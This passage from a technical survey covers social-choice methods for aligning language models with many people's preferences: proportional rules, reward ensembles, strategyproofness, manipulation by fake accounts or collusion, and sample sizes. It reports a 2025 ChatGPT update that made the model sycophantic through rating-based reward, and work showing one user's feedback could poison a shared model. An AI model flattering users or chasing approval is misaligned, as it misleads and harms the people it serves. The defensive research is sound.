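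The guarantee assumes that everyone's values are comparable on one scale, that everyone is equally consistent, and that choices follow the formula. People with mild preferences can still be perfectly consistent, for example if they always prefer the shorter answer. In the older theory of distortion, where people answer without noise, there is no limit to the share of welfare that the Borda count can lose. Gölz and colleagues also study one prompt at a time and do not address generalization to new prompts.

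The bounds also don't show that Nash learning usually delivers more welfare, because they describe the worst case. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly ordinary training can do when the comparisons come from the reference model, which is a natural way to collect them. A 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, cited in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

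The basic objection to maximizing total welfare is that a designer can't maximize something nobody has measured. This objection applies to ordinary comparison data, but developers can collect more informative data. The survey describes proofs that, under some conditions on people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people the population contains and how common each type is. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal much more than asking them to choose between two, and the time someone takes to answer gives some indication of how strongly they feel. A developer could also give more weight to people with more at stake, if it can justify the weights.

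### Caring about how welfare is shared

Total welfare ignores who gets it. The survey compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2. Egalitarian welfare looks only at whoever gains least, so it prefers the first response by 2 to 1. Nash welfare multiplies people's gains together. With one person from each half, it prefers the first response by $2 \times 2 = 4$ to $3 \times 1 = 3$. (It shares only its name with Nash learning, since both go back to the mathematician John Nash.)

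Suppose the chatbot can vary its behavior and leaves out the allergy warnings with probability $q$. Each person in the majority then gains $q$ on average, and each person in the minority gains $5(1 - q)$. Egalitarian welfare is highest when these gains are equal, at $q = 5/6$. The minority gets its way only a sixth of the time, because each of its members gains five times as much from getting their way as a member of the majority does. Some people will find this perverse, since it gives less influence to those with more to gain. Egalitarian welfare is more attractive when the numbers measure how well people's lives go overall, and not just what they gain from one choice.

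Maximizing Nash welfare means maximizing $q^{60}(5(1 - q))^{40}$, which gives $q = 0.6$. The 5 doesn't affect the best value of $q$, because multiplying anyone's gains by a constant multiplies the whole product by a constant. With two options and no overlap in what people want, maximizing Nash welfare therefore gives proportional shares, however much each side cares.

Single comparisons between responses don't contain enough information to maximize total welfare or achieve proportional shares. Votes split evenly both when everyone is indifferent between two responses and when half the people love one and half love the other. Some developers divide raters into groups, train a reward model for each, and maximize the reward of the worst-off group. That requires deciding who belongs to which group.

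### Giving each first choice its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* aims for shares without any information about groups. It sorts people by their first choice and proposes two axioms:

- Population-proportional alignment: the model gives each option at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the share of people who rank it first. If $\alpha = 1$, the shares match exactly.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can't push its favorite above a limit that rises with the group's size. It can reach 100 percent only if it includes everyone.

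A simple rule, drawing a rater at random and giving that person's first choice, satisfies both perfectly. But pairwise comparisons don't reveal first choices. Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and nobody ranks B first. If the two halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but half the people rank B first.

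The paper's rule works around this with upper limits. If 8 of the 23 raters prefer A to C, at most 8 can rank A first. Each option's lowest win rate against any other option, $u$, is therefore a ceiling on its share of first choices. The rule gives each option a probability proportional to its ceiling. The ceilings for the 23 raters are 8 for A, 11 for B and 10 for C:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
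| Borda count | 0 percent | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Maximal lottery | 27 percent | 64 percent | 9 percent |
| Random rater's first choice | 35 percent | 39 percent | 26 percent |
| Shares based on ceilings | 28 percent | 38 percent | 34 percent |

The ceilings add up to 29, and the paper proves that every group gets at least 23/29, or 79 percent, of its share. Anyone with the comparison data can calculate this guarantee. In general, no method that uses only pairwise results can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share when there are $M$ options, which is 20 percent for ten options. The rule also satisfies Pareto optimality and never makes an option less likely when someone ranks it higher. A group of 20 percent of the raters can't raise its favorite's probability above 60 percent by misreporting.

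No rule can combine this kind of proportionality with Condorcet consistency. If people split 60 to 40 between A and B, a Condorcet-consistent rule must always choose A, while a proportional rule must sometimes choose B. The paper therefore adds a parameter, $k$, and makes each option's probability proportional to $u e^{ku}$. At $k = 0$, the probabilities match the 60 to 40 split. At $k = 10$, A's probability is 92 percent, and as $k$ grows further, the rule approaches one that always picks a Condorcet winner.

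The team tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary training and Nash learning recommended films that people preferred to a random one about 78 and 77 percent of the time, but at least one group's favorite got no share. With the dial at zero, people preferred the proportional rule's recommendations to a random film only 60 percent of the time, a considerable loss in average satisfaction, but every group got at least 49 percent of its share.

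The results for language models are weaker. In a test with simulated raters and ten colors, the worst-served group got 9 percent of its share with the dial at zero. In a larger test on general prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it got 14 percent for preferences about expertise and 50 percent for preferences about style. With direct preference optimization, a common method that doesn't use a separate reward model, the shares were 13 and 38 percent. The team attributes the small differences partly to noise in the judge's classifications.

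### Training several reward functions

Another way to preserve proportional shares is to use several reward functions instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small ensemble of weighted reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the allergy warnings, an ensemble of five equally weighted functions could be calibrated, with three favoring A and two favoring B. The developer then trains a separate policy on each function.

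Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But an approximately calibrated ensemble can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of 25 random raters, the average squared error would be at most 0.01, so the shares would typically be off by 10 percentage points or less.

Real raters' reward functions are hidden, so Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble step by step. They fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit each new one to the remaining error, and readjust the weights after each addition. They tested this on four public datasets, with up to eight reward models per ensemble. Two to four models were enough to match the shares on new prompts better than any single reward function could by scoring one response higher than the other. A single function is easy to beat on contested pairs, since it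 must treat a 60 to 40 split as 100 to 0. More interestingly, the reward models in each ensemble ranked responses differently.

Even an ensemble that matches the population's split on every pair may not represent the people in it. In the example where every pair splits evenly, a perfectly calibrated ensemble could give B half the time even if nobody ranks B first. To fix this, developers would need to collect rankings or ask people to pick the best of several responses. The paper also proves that a developer can remove extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration. But it measures how extreme a function is by how often it disagrees with the population, so this could also remove a small minority with consistent views.

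### Different answers to the same question

The obvious objection to proportional shares is that people who ask the same question get different answers. For the recipe chatbot, varying the answer is arguably the worst of the three behaviors, even though it doesn't have the lowest total in the table. Someone who has seen a few allergy warnings may assume that a recipe without one is safe.

Halpern and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a randomly drawn answer on highly contested or sensitive issues, though neutral wording can hide bias. An ensemble can also avoid random draws by showing one answer from each policy, merging the answers into a single statement, or picking the policy that best fits what a user has asked for.

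If a user asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets, a model can describe the main positions, argue from a perspective the user names, or give each position as often as people hold it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat these as separate goals that need separate tests. Only the third requires inconsistent answers. A developer who wants to respect minorities on political questions can usually choose one of the first two, although this makes answers longer or requires more work from the user. But neither helps when the model has to act, for example by accepting or refusing a request.

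A model can also match the overall shares while misrepresenting every group. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gives A the correct overall share of 50 percent, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

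## Guarding the result against manipulation

A developer who has settled on an aim still has to ask whether people's answers are genuine. Someone who cares how a popular chatbot talks about their religion or their products may try to tilt the result. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts society's aggregate values toward an outcome that the person acting prefers. This covers at least four threats, which need different defenses:

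- A rater exaggerates to pull the result toward what they want.
- One person answers many times from different accounts.
- A group of real people agrees on what to answer.
- Someone changes what people value before the developer asks them.

Suppose three raters score how blunt a chatbot should be from 0 to 10, and their honest scores are 3, 6 and 6. The mean is 5. If the first rater reports 0, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. The median, or middle score, is 6 either way. But if the first rater opens two more accounts and reports 3 from each, the scores are 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median is 3. Persuading one of the others to want 3 would also lower the median to 3, without anyone lying.

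### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that exaggeration and other false answers are impossible to rule out in general. A rule is strategyproof if nobody ever gets a result they like better by misreporting. Any strategyproof rule that accepts every possible set of rankings, always names one winner, and lets at least three options win is a dictatorship.

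Of the 23 raters whose majorities formed a cycle, nine ranked the replies B, C, A, and two of those nine could manipulate either of two common rules. The switch to B, A, C that gave B the Borda win could have been a lie rather than a change of mind. If everyone is honest, instant runoff picks A, the two raters' last choice. If the two falsely put C first, the rule eliminates B, and their second choice, C, wins.

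The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, where majority rule is strategyproof. It also doesn't cover rules that return a lottery, but Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery rule has to be a mix of rules that each depend on one rater's ranking or can only return two fixed options. The theorem shows that someone can gain by manipulation in some situation, but not how often. A manipulator usually has to know roughly what others will answer. Raters in preference training rarely know this, which gives some protection, though less once a developer publishes its rule and past results.

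Finally, the theorem assumes that people may rank the options in any order. The median escapes by assuming that they don't.

### When the median works

The median is strategyproof if each rater likes a result less the further it is from their ideal on either side, which is the condition Black used to rule out cycles. The first rater wants 3 and the median is 6. Any report below 6 doesn't change the median, and a report above 6 can only raise it. For the same reason, a rater who wants more than the median can't raise it. Groups can't gain either, because members on the same side of the median can't move it toward them, and members on opposite sides want it to move in opposite directions.

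With an even number of raters, averaging the two middle scores lets a rater gain by misreporting. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two raters who want 0 and 1. If both report honestly, the average is 0.5, but the first rater can get 0 by reporting −1. Economist Hervé Moulin's 1980 solution is to add a fixed artificial score so that there is always a single middle score.

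Using the mean also gives raters a reason to exaggerate in response to each other. Once the first of the three raters reports 0, the other two can bring the mean back to 6 by reporting 9 each. None of the three can then do better by changing their own score, but the developer would see scores of 0, 9 and 9 and conclude that people disagree far more than they do.

People can exaggerate in pairwise comparisons too, even if they always pick the option they prefer. When people's choices were noisy, majority rule kept the recipe chatbot's allergy warnings because users who mildly disliked them sometimes picked them anyway. If those users rejected the warnings every time, the warnings would disappear.

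### Several dimensions at once

Chatbot responses differ in many ways at once, and the median doesn't extend easily to that case. One natural extension is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the raters' ideal points. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that every rater pulls on it with equal force, however far away their ideal is. A colluding minority therefore can't move it anywhere they want, whereas even a single rater can do that to an average if there is no limit on how high or low scores can go.

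But raters can still gain by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, across all possible situations, there is no limit to how many times closer a lie can bring the result to the rater's ideal point. Large gains require unusual ideal points, and there is a limit for typical large populations. Still, the best lies tend to exaggerate the issues on which people are most polarized, so if everyone lied, the other issues could stop affecting the result.

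Taking the median separately on each scale is strategyproof if what a rater wants on one scale doesn't depend on the result on another, but it can violate Pareto optimality. Suppose three raters each want one unit of a different quality (warmth, detail or humor) and none of the other two. The scores on each scale are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 on all three, and the chatbot has none of the qualities. Every rater would prefer a third of a unit of each, which is a distance of 0.82 from each ideal instead of 1. Groups can also manipulate the rule, since the three raters could get this better result by all asking for it.

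Even so, Jia (2026) proves in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* that, with three or more raters, no other deterministic, strategyproof rule that satisfies anonymity has a better worst-case guarantee on the total distance to people's ideals. Under this rule, that distance is at most about 1.55 times the smallest possible. The result depends on which scales the designer uses, though, and there is no obviously correct set of scales for the features inside a reward model.

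### The cost of strategyproof preference training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when raters try to influence the trained model. Each of $k$ raters values a response at a weighted sum of its features, using private weights. Each rater judges $n$ comparisons that the developer picks in advance, and their answers are noisy, following the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater answers as if they had different weights, to get a model they like better. The developer wants the model with the highest average value to the raters.

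Suppose response a has the features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. A method that maximizes average value picks a, which is worth 1/2 to each rater. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature by giving it a weight of −1, a appears to be worth nothing to rater 1. The method then picks b, which is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and nothing to rater 2. A similar lie works against a method that protects the worst-off rater. A single liar can also eliminate almost all the value for everyone else by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

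Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method delivers at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average value. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a dictator values X at 1 and Y at just under 1, while nine other raters value Y at 1 and X at 0. The dictator chooses X, which has a total value of 1, although Y would have provided almost 10. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help if each of the ten raters has a different favorite that is worthless to the others and all share a close second choice, because the lottery never picks that second choice.

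To do better, the researchers settle for approximate strategyproofness and add assumptions. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that fit each rater's answers reasonably well.
3. Take the median weight on each feature, for every combination of weights within those ranges.
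4. Choose the model that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The main assumption is that a model can raise or lower its average level of each feature without affecting the others. The best model then turns each feature fully up or fully down, depending on whether the median weight is positive or negative, so the method in effect holds a majority vote on each feature. If the median is negative, a rater who wants more of that feature can't make the median positive, whatever they report. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would always be the best strategy.

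With limited data, an estimation error can flip a sign, and a lie may sometimes pay. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the possible gain is at most

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is larger when a rater's comparisons cover the possible models less well. The comparisons have to cover every model that a lie might produce, as well as the best one. Four times as many comparisons per rater cut the limit in half.

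These conditions are hard to meet because features seldom vary independently. A longer answer, for example, usually also has more detail and more caveats. The method also needs a lot of data from each person. Its upper limit on lost welfare has one term that shrinks as the number of raters $k$ increases, $\sqrt{d/k}$, and another that grows, $k\sqrt{d/n}$. To keep the second term constant, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

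The proof that the method approaches the best average value also has a gap. It assumes that the median of people's weights approaches the average as more raters join, which is false when opinions are lopsided. In the allergy example, 60 people put a weight of −1 on warnings and 40 put a weight of 5 on them. The average is 1.4 but the median is −1, so the method would leave out the warnings however many such people it asked.

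### Other ways to make honesty pay

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion by treating each question the deployed model will face as a separate choice between two answers. The vote on each question counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating a preference achieves nothing. Any rule that settles each question by such a vote is strategyproof, as long as it follows unanimous votes and extra support never hurts an answer. One such rule answers each question as a randomly chosen person would.

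They also show that ordinary training on pooled labels can have the same effect on people's expected welfare as such a rule. This requires that raters always pick the answer they prefer, that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and that the model answers with the probabilities it learned from the labels. The equivalence therefore wouldn't hold for a model that training has pushed much further toward high-scoring answers. The result is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples concern methods that estimate each rater's weights and then pick the best response outright.

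Giving the answer a randomly chosen person would give can lose almost all the achievable welfare if a few people care a great deal and everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Their findings are reassuring about typical disagreements, but less so about ones like the allergy warnings.

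When people's judgments can later be checked against the truth, a developer can give more influence to those who were accurate. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study a platform where people report on matters such as traffic jams, which road sensors later confirm or refute. The platform gives more weight to people whose reports were accurate, and Hao and Duan prove that this makes honesty the best strategy for anyone who wants long-term influence. The total excess error, compared with always trusting the most accurate person, grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average excess per round to a tenth. Under the median, the average excess never disappears, because the most accurate person never gets full control. The method can't be used to decide how blunt a chatbot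 should be, because no sensor can later show which answer was right.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers methods that use payments. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, people pay for the loss their report causes others. In the earlier example, three raters' values for A, B and C added up to 12, 8 and 6. Without rater 1, C would have won, giving the other two a total of 6. They get only 2 from A, so rater 1 pays 4 and the others pay nothing. Lying can't reduce what someone pays for a given result. It can only change the result, which never leaves them better off after the payment. However, few people would pay to rate a chatbot, and those with more money could afford more influence.

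Other schemes pay raters when their answers match someone else's. These payments can discourage careless work, but they also give raters with unusual views a reason to hide those views.

### One person with many accounts

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. The median isn't, as the first rater's two extra accounts showed, and no rule that responds to majorities can be. Suppose a rule treats options A and B alike, doesn't depend on who is behind each account, and never leaves people worse off for taking part. If one person supports each option, the rule has to choose A or B with equal probability. It has to do the same when 99 accounts support A and one supports B, because if A had a better than even chance, the lone supporter of A in the two-person vote could gain by opening 98 extra accounts.

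If the number of people who hold a view is meant to affect the result, the developer needs to check that each account belongs to a different person. But checking identity excludes people without documents and may deter those who don't want a company to know their views on abortion or their own government. A trusted third party could reduce the privacy problem by checking identities and giving each person one anonymous token, so that the developer never learns who said what. Recruiting people at random is simpler because attackers can't volunteer for the panel, but other people who want to take part can't volunteer either.

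*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that the usual checks on paid raters (contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers) aren't feasible with anonymous users. It proposes using known differences in quality between models to filter and weight these users' answers. This can catch careless users, but it may also reduce the influence of people who sincerely prefer the supposedly worse model.

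Identity checks don't stop real people from coordinating. Some rules limit the damage, such as the proportional rule that caps how far a group can raise its favorite's probability. An and Du list resistance to realistic coalitions as an open problem. Coordination isn't always dishonest. A patients' association that urges its members to take part and answer truthfully may correct their absence from the data, but in an open poll it can also make them look more numerous than they are.

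### Honest feedback can mislead too

Some evidence suggests that shared models are vulnerable to hostile feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's prompts and votes could change what a model told everyone. They tested this in a simulated training process with small open models. Commercial developers may filter out such attempts, but the result undermines the idea that a large volume of feedback automatically outweighs one person's.

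The best-documented failure, which involved no attack, was a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in late April 2025. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it and no test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI launched it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

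A strategyproof rule would not have prevented this, because the users weren't lying. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, not whether the answer was good for them. Better incentives and identity checks help against strategic manipulation, but reducing innocent bias requires better questions. For example, a developer could ask people a week later whether the advice helped, or ask someone other than the person the model had flattered.

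### Changing what people value

Baum argues that research on social choice for AI mostly treats people's values as fixed, although advertising, propaganda and forced assimilation can change them. No voting rule can detect this, because people whose views have changed answer sincerely. An extreme form of manipulation is to change who exists to be consulted. For example, if AI systems ever gained a say, someone could create as many supporters as they liked by copying software.

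Designers can manipulate the result as well. They can ask loaded questions, or compare several defensible rules and pick the one that favors the outcome they want. A developer can guard against the second tactic by choosing the rule before seeing any answers.

Some influence on people's values, such as education and honest argument, is good, so developers shouldn't try to keep opinions from changing. Baum suggests three possible tests for telling good influence from bad: whether society's existing decision process, such as its laws, allows it, whether it improves how the system counts and measures people's values, or whether a separate ethical theory approves of it. Laws are a weak guide in an authoritarian country. The ethical theory can't come from the aggregated values, because the influence may have distorted them. This is a serious objection to the hope that aggregation will let developers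 avoid making moral judgments of their own.

The problem is even harder when a chatbot affects the opinions of the people who later rate it. If an update makes users like flattery more, their honest feedback will favor more flattery.

### What to monitor, and what resistance costs

A developer can't observe motives, but it can track several warning signs:

- How much the result changes when it leaves out one person, or a cluster of accounts with similar wording or timing.
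- Whether open feedback differs from the answers of a randomly recruited panel.
- Whether answers shift suddenly after an advertising campaign or a model update.
- How much a simulated rater can gain by lying. An and Du warn that such searches can miss the most profitable lies, so a low number doesn't prove that a rule is safe.

None of these signs proves bad faith. A small religious community may give similar answers at similar times because its members agree, so a person should investigate the pattern before anyone deletes the data. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good. This policy seems right for sycophancy, which user ratings can reward, but it also gives the company's staff more power to overrule users.

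Rules that better resist manipulation usually respond less to what people want. When the first rater's honest score changes from 3 to 5, the mean rises but the median stays at 6. Yet the median can also be too responsive. If 51 people want a score of 6 and 50 want 0, the median is 6 and the mean is about 3. If one person switches from 6 to 0, the median drops to 0, while the mean falls by only 0.06. So when raters are almost evenly split, exaggeration is useless under the median, but persuading or bribing a single rater can be very valuable.

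The more damage manipulation could do, the more it is worth spending to protect against it. Open feedback, with a cap on each account, is probably good enough for a default tone that users can change and the developer can quickly restore. For refusals and political content, which affect people who never gave feedback, a recruited panel is worth the extra cost.

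## Handling millions of people who each answer few questions

Every person on a recruited panel costs money, and most people will answer only a few questions about how a chatbot should behave. To work with millions of people, a developer has to count the answers, compute the result, ask questions that reveal enough, and generalize to people and prompts it never reached. Counting and computing take almost no extra work as the population grows, but asking and generalizing are much harder.

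### Counting the answers

Suppose a developer asks $n$ randomly chosen people whether they prefer A to B. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample's share differs from the population's by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\text{error} > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, $n$ has to be about 18,400. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so this is enough for a country or for the whole world. (The approximation that pollsters normally use gives 9,604, because Hoeffding's inequality is more cautious.)

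To estimate many shares at once, the developer divides the 5 percent risk of error among them. Estimating the shares for all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 responses to within one percentage point takes about 84,000 people, less than five times as many as a single pair requires.

Each pair needs 84,000 answers, which comes to 42 billion answers across all pairs. If each person judges 50 pairs, the developer needs 840 million people.

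Some rules need far fewer answers. Each comparison of a response with a random opponent provides one observation of its Borda score. Estimating all 1,000 Borda scores to within one percentage point takes about 53 million comparisons, or roughly a million people judging 50 pairs each. Copeland's rule requires knowing the winner of every pair, and an estimate with a one-point margin of error can't show which response won a vote of 50.1 to 49.9. A maximal lottery is less sensitive to such errors. If every estimated vote share is off by at most one point, the lottery computed from those estimates still wins at least 49 percent of comparisons against any opponent.

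### Computing the result

Once the pairwise shares are in a table, the number of raters no longer affects the computation. The Borda count and Copeland's rule need one pass through the table, which has about a million entries for 1,000 responses. Halpern and colleagues note that a linear program finds the maximal lottery for a finite list of responses.

Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments, is much harder to compute. Ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings, and 20 have about 2.4 quintillion. Good algorithms don't check them all, but John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard. When the majority judgments form a consistent ranking, that ranking is the answer, so the computation can be hard only when they form a cycle. Four candidate responses have just 24 possible rankings, so computing time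 is a reason to avoid Kemeny's rule only for long lists.

### What one answer per person leaves out

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study how much a developer can learn from one or two comparisons per person. They assume that each person values a response at a weighted sum of its $d$ features, and that each person's vector of weights, $\theta$, has length 1. A person picks the first of two responses when $\theta \cdot q$ is positive, where $q$ is the first response's feature vector minus the second's.

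Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average value. The developer draws $q$ at random from all directions. The directions in which a given person says yes are spread evenly around that person's $\theta$, so their average points the same way as $\theta$. Averaging over people, each of whom answers one question, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}[a\,q]$$

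where $a$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $c_d$ is a known constant. The average weights then give the average value of any response. The number of people needed grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$.

This seems to contradict the proof in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that, in general, anonymous comparisons don't reveal average values. For the recipe chatbot, a 60 to 40 vote against allergy warnings doesn't show that the minority cares five times as much. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the developer can trade any feature against any other. People who care little about warnings must then care more about something else, and the developer can detect this by asking, for example, whether they would accept warnings in return for a clearer recipe. The method fails if some people care less about everything.

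Even with these assumptions, one answer per person doesn't show how unequally a response treats people, which an egalitarian designer needs to know. Suppose responses vary in frankness and length. In one population, half the people want frank responses, half want gentle ones, and nobody cares about length. In another, half want long ones, half want short ones, and nobody cares about frankness. Any single question splits both populations evenly. But a very frank response would delight half of the first population and annoy the other half, while nobody in the second would mind the frankness.

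We can distinguish the populations by asking each person two questions, each a choice between a frank response and a gentle one. The frank response is slightly longer than the gentle one in the first question and slightly shorter in the second.

| Population | Choose frank on the first question | Choose frank on the second | Give the same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over frankness | 50 percent | 50 percent | 100 percent |
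| Divided over length | 50 percent | 50 percent | 0 percent |

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are always enough to recover the spread of people's values and, in principle, the whole distribution of their weights. Estimating the spread is practical, since the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$, the number of features. Finer details may require far more people. For the fourth moment, which reflects how extreme the outlying values are, their upper limit on the number of people needed grows with $d^2$ if each person answers four questions, but with $(d+1)^{14}$ if each answers two. With ten features, those factors are 100 and about 380 trillion. A better method might need fewer people, but the proof that two comparisons are enough does not show that a practical number of people would be.

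The average and spread of a response's value to different people give an estimate of its Nash welfare, measured as a geometric mean. The estimate is accurate to within about 4 percent if the response is worth at most four times as much to the person it serves best as to the person it serves worst. If that ratio can reach 100, the estimate could be off by more than a factor of seven.

A single question can also work if it asks how strong a preference is, for example whether one response is *much* better. A pair of responses that differ only in frankness produces many strong preferences in the population divided over frankness and none in the other population. Ge and colleagues haven't worked out how many people this method needs.

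*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when people have to pick one option, a split can reflect either lasting differences between them or the lack of a clear preference. An "about the same" button helps separate the two.

The easiest improvement is to record which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect comparisons without this record. Without it, a dataset with 20 answers per person reveals no more about how much people's judgments differ than one with a single answer from each of 20 times as many people. Giving each person a random code preserves the link without storing a name.

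### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Even with better questions, most people will not be asked about most responses. Conitzer and colleagues propose training a model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular response, given the prompt, the response and a description of the person. People could give feedback in whatever form suits them, including written comments, and a language model would convert it into ratings for training.

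The developer then writes descriptions of, say, 1,000 raters who together match the population, predicts each one's rating of every candidate, and applies a rule to the predictions. There are several points at which to do this:

- During preference training, the combined ratings can replace the reward model's scores.
- The winning response can serve as an example for the model to imitate.
- In the live system, the model can write several candidates for each prompt and return the winner of a simulated vote.

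The live version takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates and 1,000 simulated raters require 20,000 predictions for every question a user asks. But every simulated rater judges every candidate, so the developer can use any rule, including those that need complete rankings.

Predicting individuals' judgments from sparse data requires assuming that people resemble each other. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that treat each person's preferences as a mix of a few shared components. With five components, a developer has to estimate only five numbers for a new person, and a handful of answers may be enough. But the components come from the people in the training data, so the model can't represent a view that none of them held. Simulating a million raters with a model trained on 500 people also makes those 500 people's answers look like a larger sample without adding any evidence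 about the population.

### Simulation-augmented generation

*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, a 2026 paper by Smitha Milli of Meta and colleagues, proposes that a chatbot consult simulated people when it answers questions about what people ought to do or think, such as whether a country should have mandatory military service. Milli and colleagues argue that the main danger with such questions is a model that steers users toward particular conclusions instead of helping them form their own. Under their method, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), the model would choose a suitable population, such as the user's country, and could let the user change it. It would ask simulated members for their views, combine these into an answer, and show whom it had consulted and how representative the answer was.

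*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) works out which simulated people to ask. A developer might simulate 1,000 members of a population of millions, but asking all 1,000 about every prompt would be slow and expensive. The system therefore "routes" each prompt to about ten of them, who should represent the rest.

The researchers define representation with an axiom called reward PJR+, short for proportional justified representation. With $n$ simulated people and $k$ places, any group $S$ of at least $\ell n/k$ people has a claim to $\ell$ places. For every response $c$ that the system leaves out, at least $\ell$ of the chosen responses $o$ must satisfy

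$$\max_{i \in S} r_i(o) \ge \min_{i \in S} r_i(c)$$

where $r_i$ is the value of a response to person $i$. In other words, some member of the group must value each of those $\ell$ responses at least as much as the group's least enthusiastic member values $c$.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people all value an omitted response at 0.8 or more. With ten places, they are entitled to three responses that at least one of them values at 0.8 or more. The axiom protects more than that one member because it also applies to every part of the group. If 100 of the 300 valued none of the chosen responses that highly, those 100 would have their own claim to a place, so at most 99 can be left without such a response.

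A budget rule satisfies the axiom. Everyone starts with one unit of money, and each place costs $n/k$, here 100. The rule first counts people as supporters only of responses they value extremely highly, then gradually lowers that threshold. As soon as a response's supporters have 100 between them, they pay for it and it gets a place. If the 300 people all support an omitted response but can't afford it, they have less than 100 left, so they have spent more than 200. At 100 per place, that money must have gone to at least three responses.

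This must be fast because it happens while a user waits. For $n$ people and $k$ places, Kraiczy and colleagues' version takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2 \log n$, compared with $k^2 n^4$ in an earlier analysis of a closely related rule. With 1,000 people and ten places, that is about 10 million steps instead of 100 trillion, ignoring constants. The earlier analysis has since been improved to nearly the same speed.

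### How many people to simulate

The number of simulated people grows only with the logarithm of the population. For a population of $n_H$ people and a failure probability of $\delta$, Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample of

$$n = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2kn_H}{\delta}$$

people is enough. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to every person's nearest neighbors in the space of opinions. Here $\varepsilon$ is the extra share of the population that a group needs before the guarantee applies. With ten places, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ means that a group needs 13 percent of the population for its first place instead of 10. At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives these sample sizes:

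| Population | Simulated people |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 11,000 |
| 330 million | 14,200 |
| 8 billion | 16,000 |

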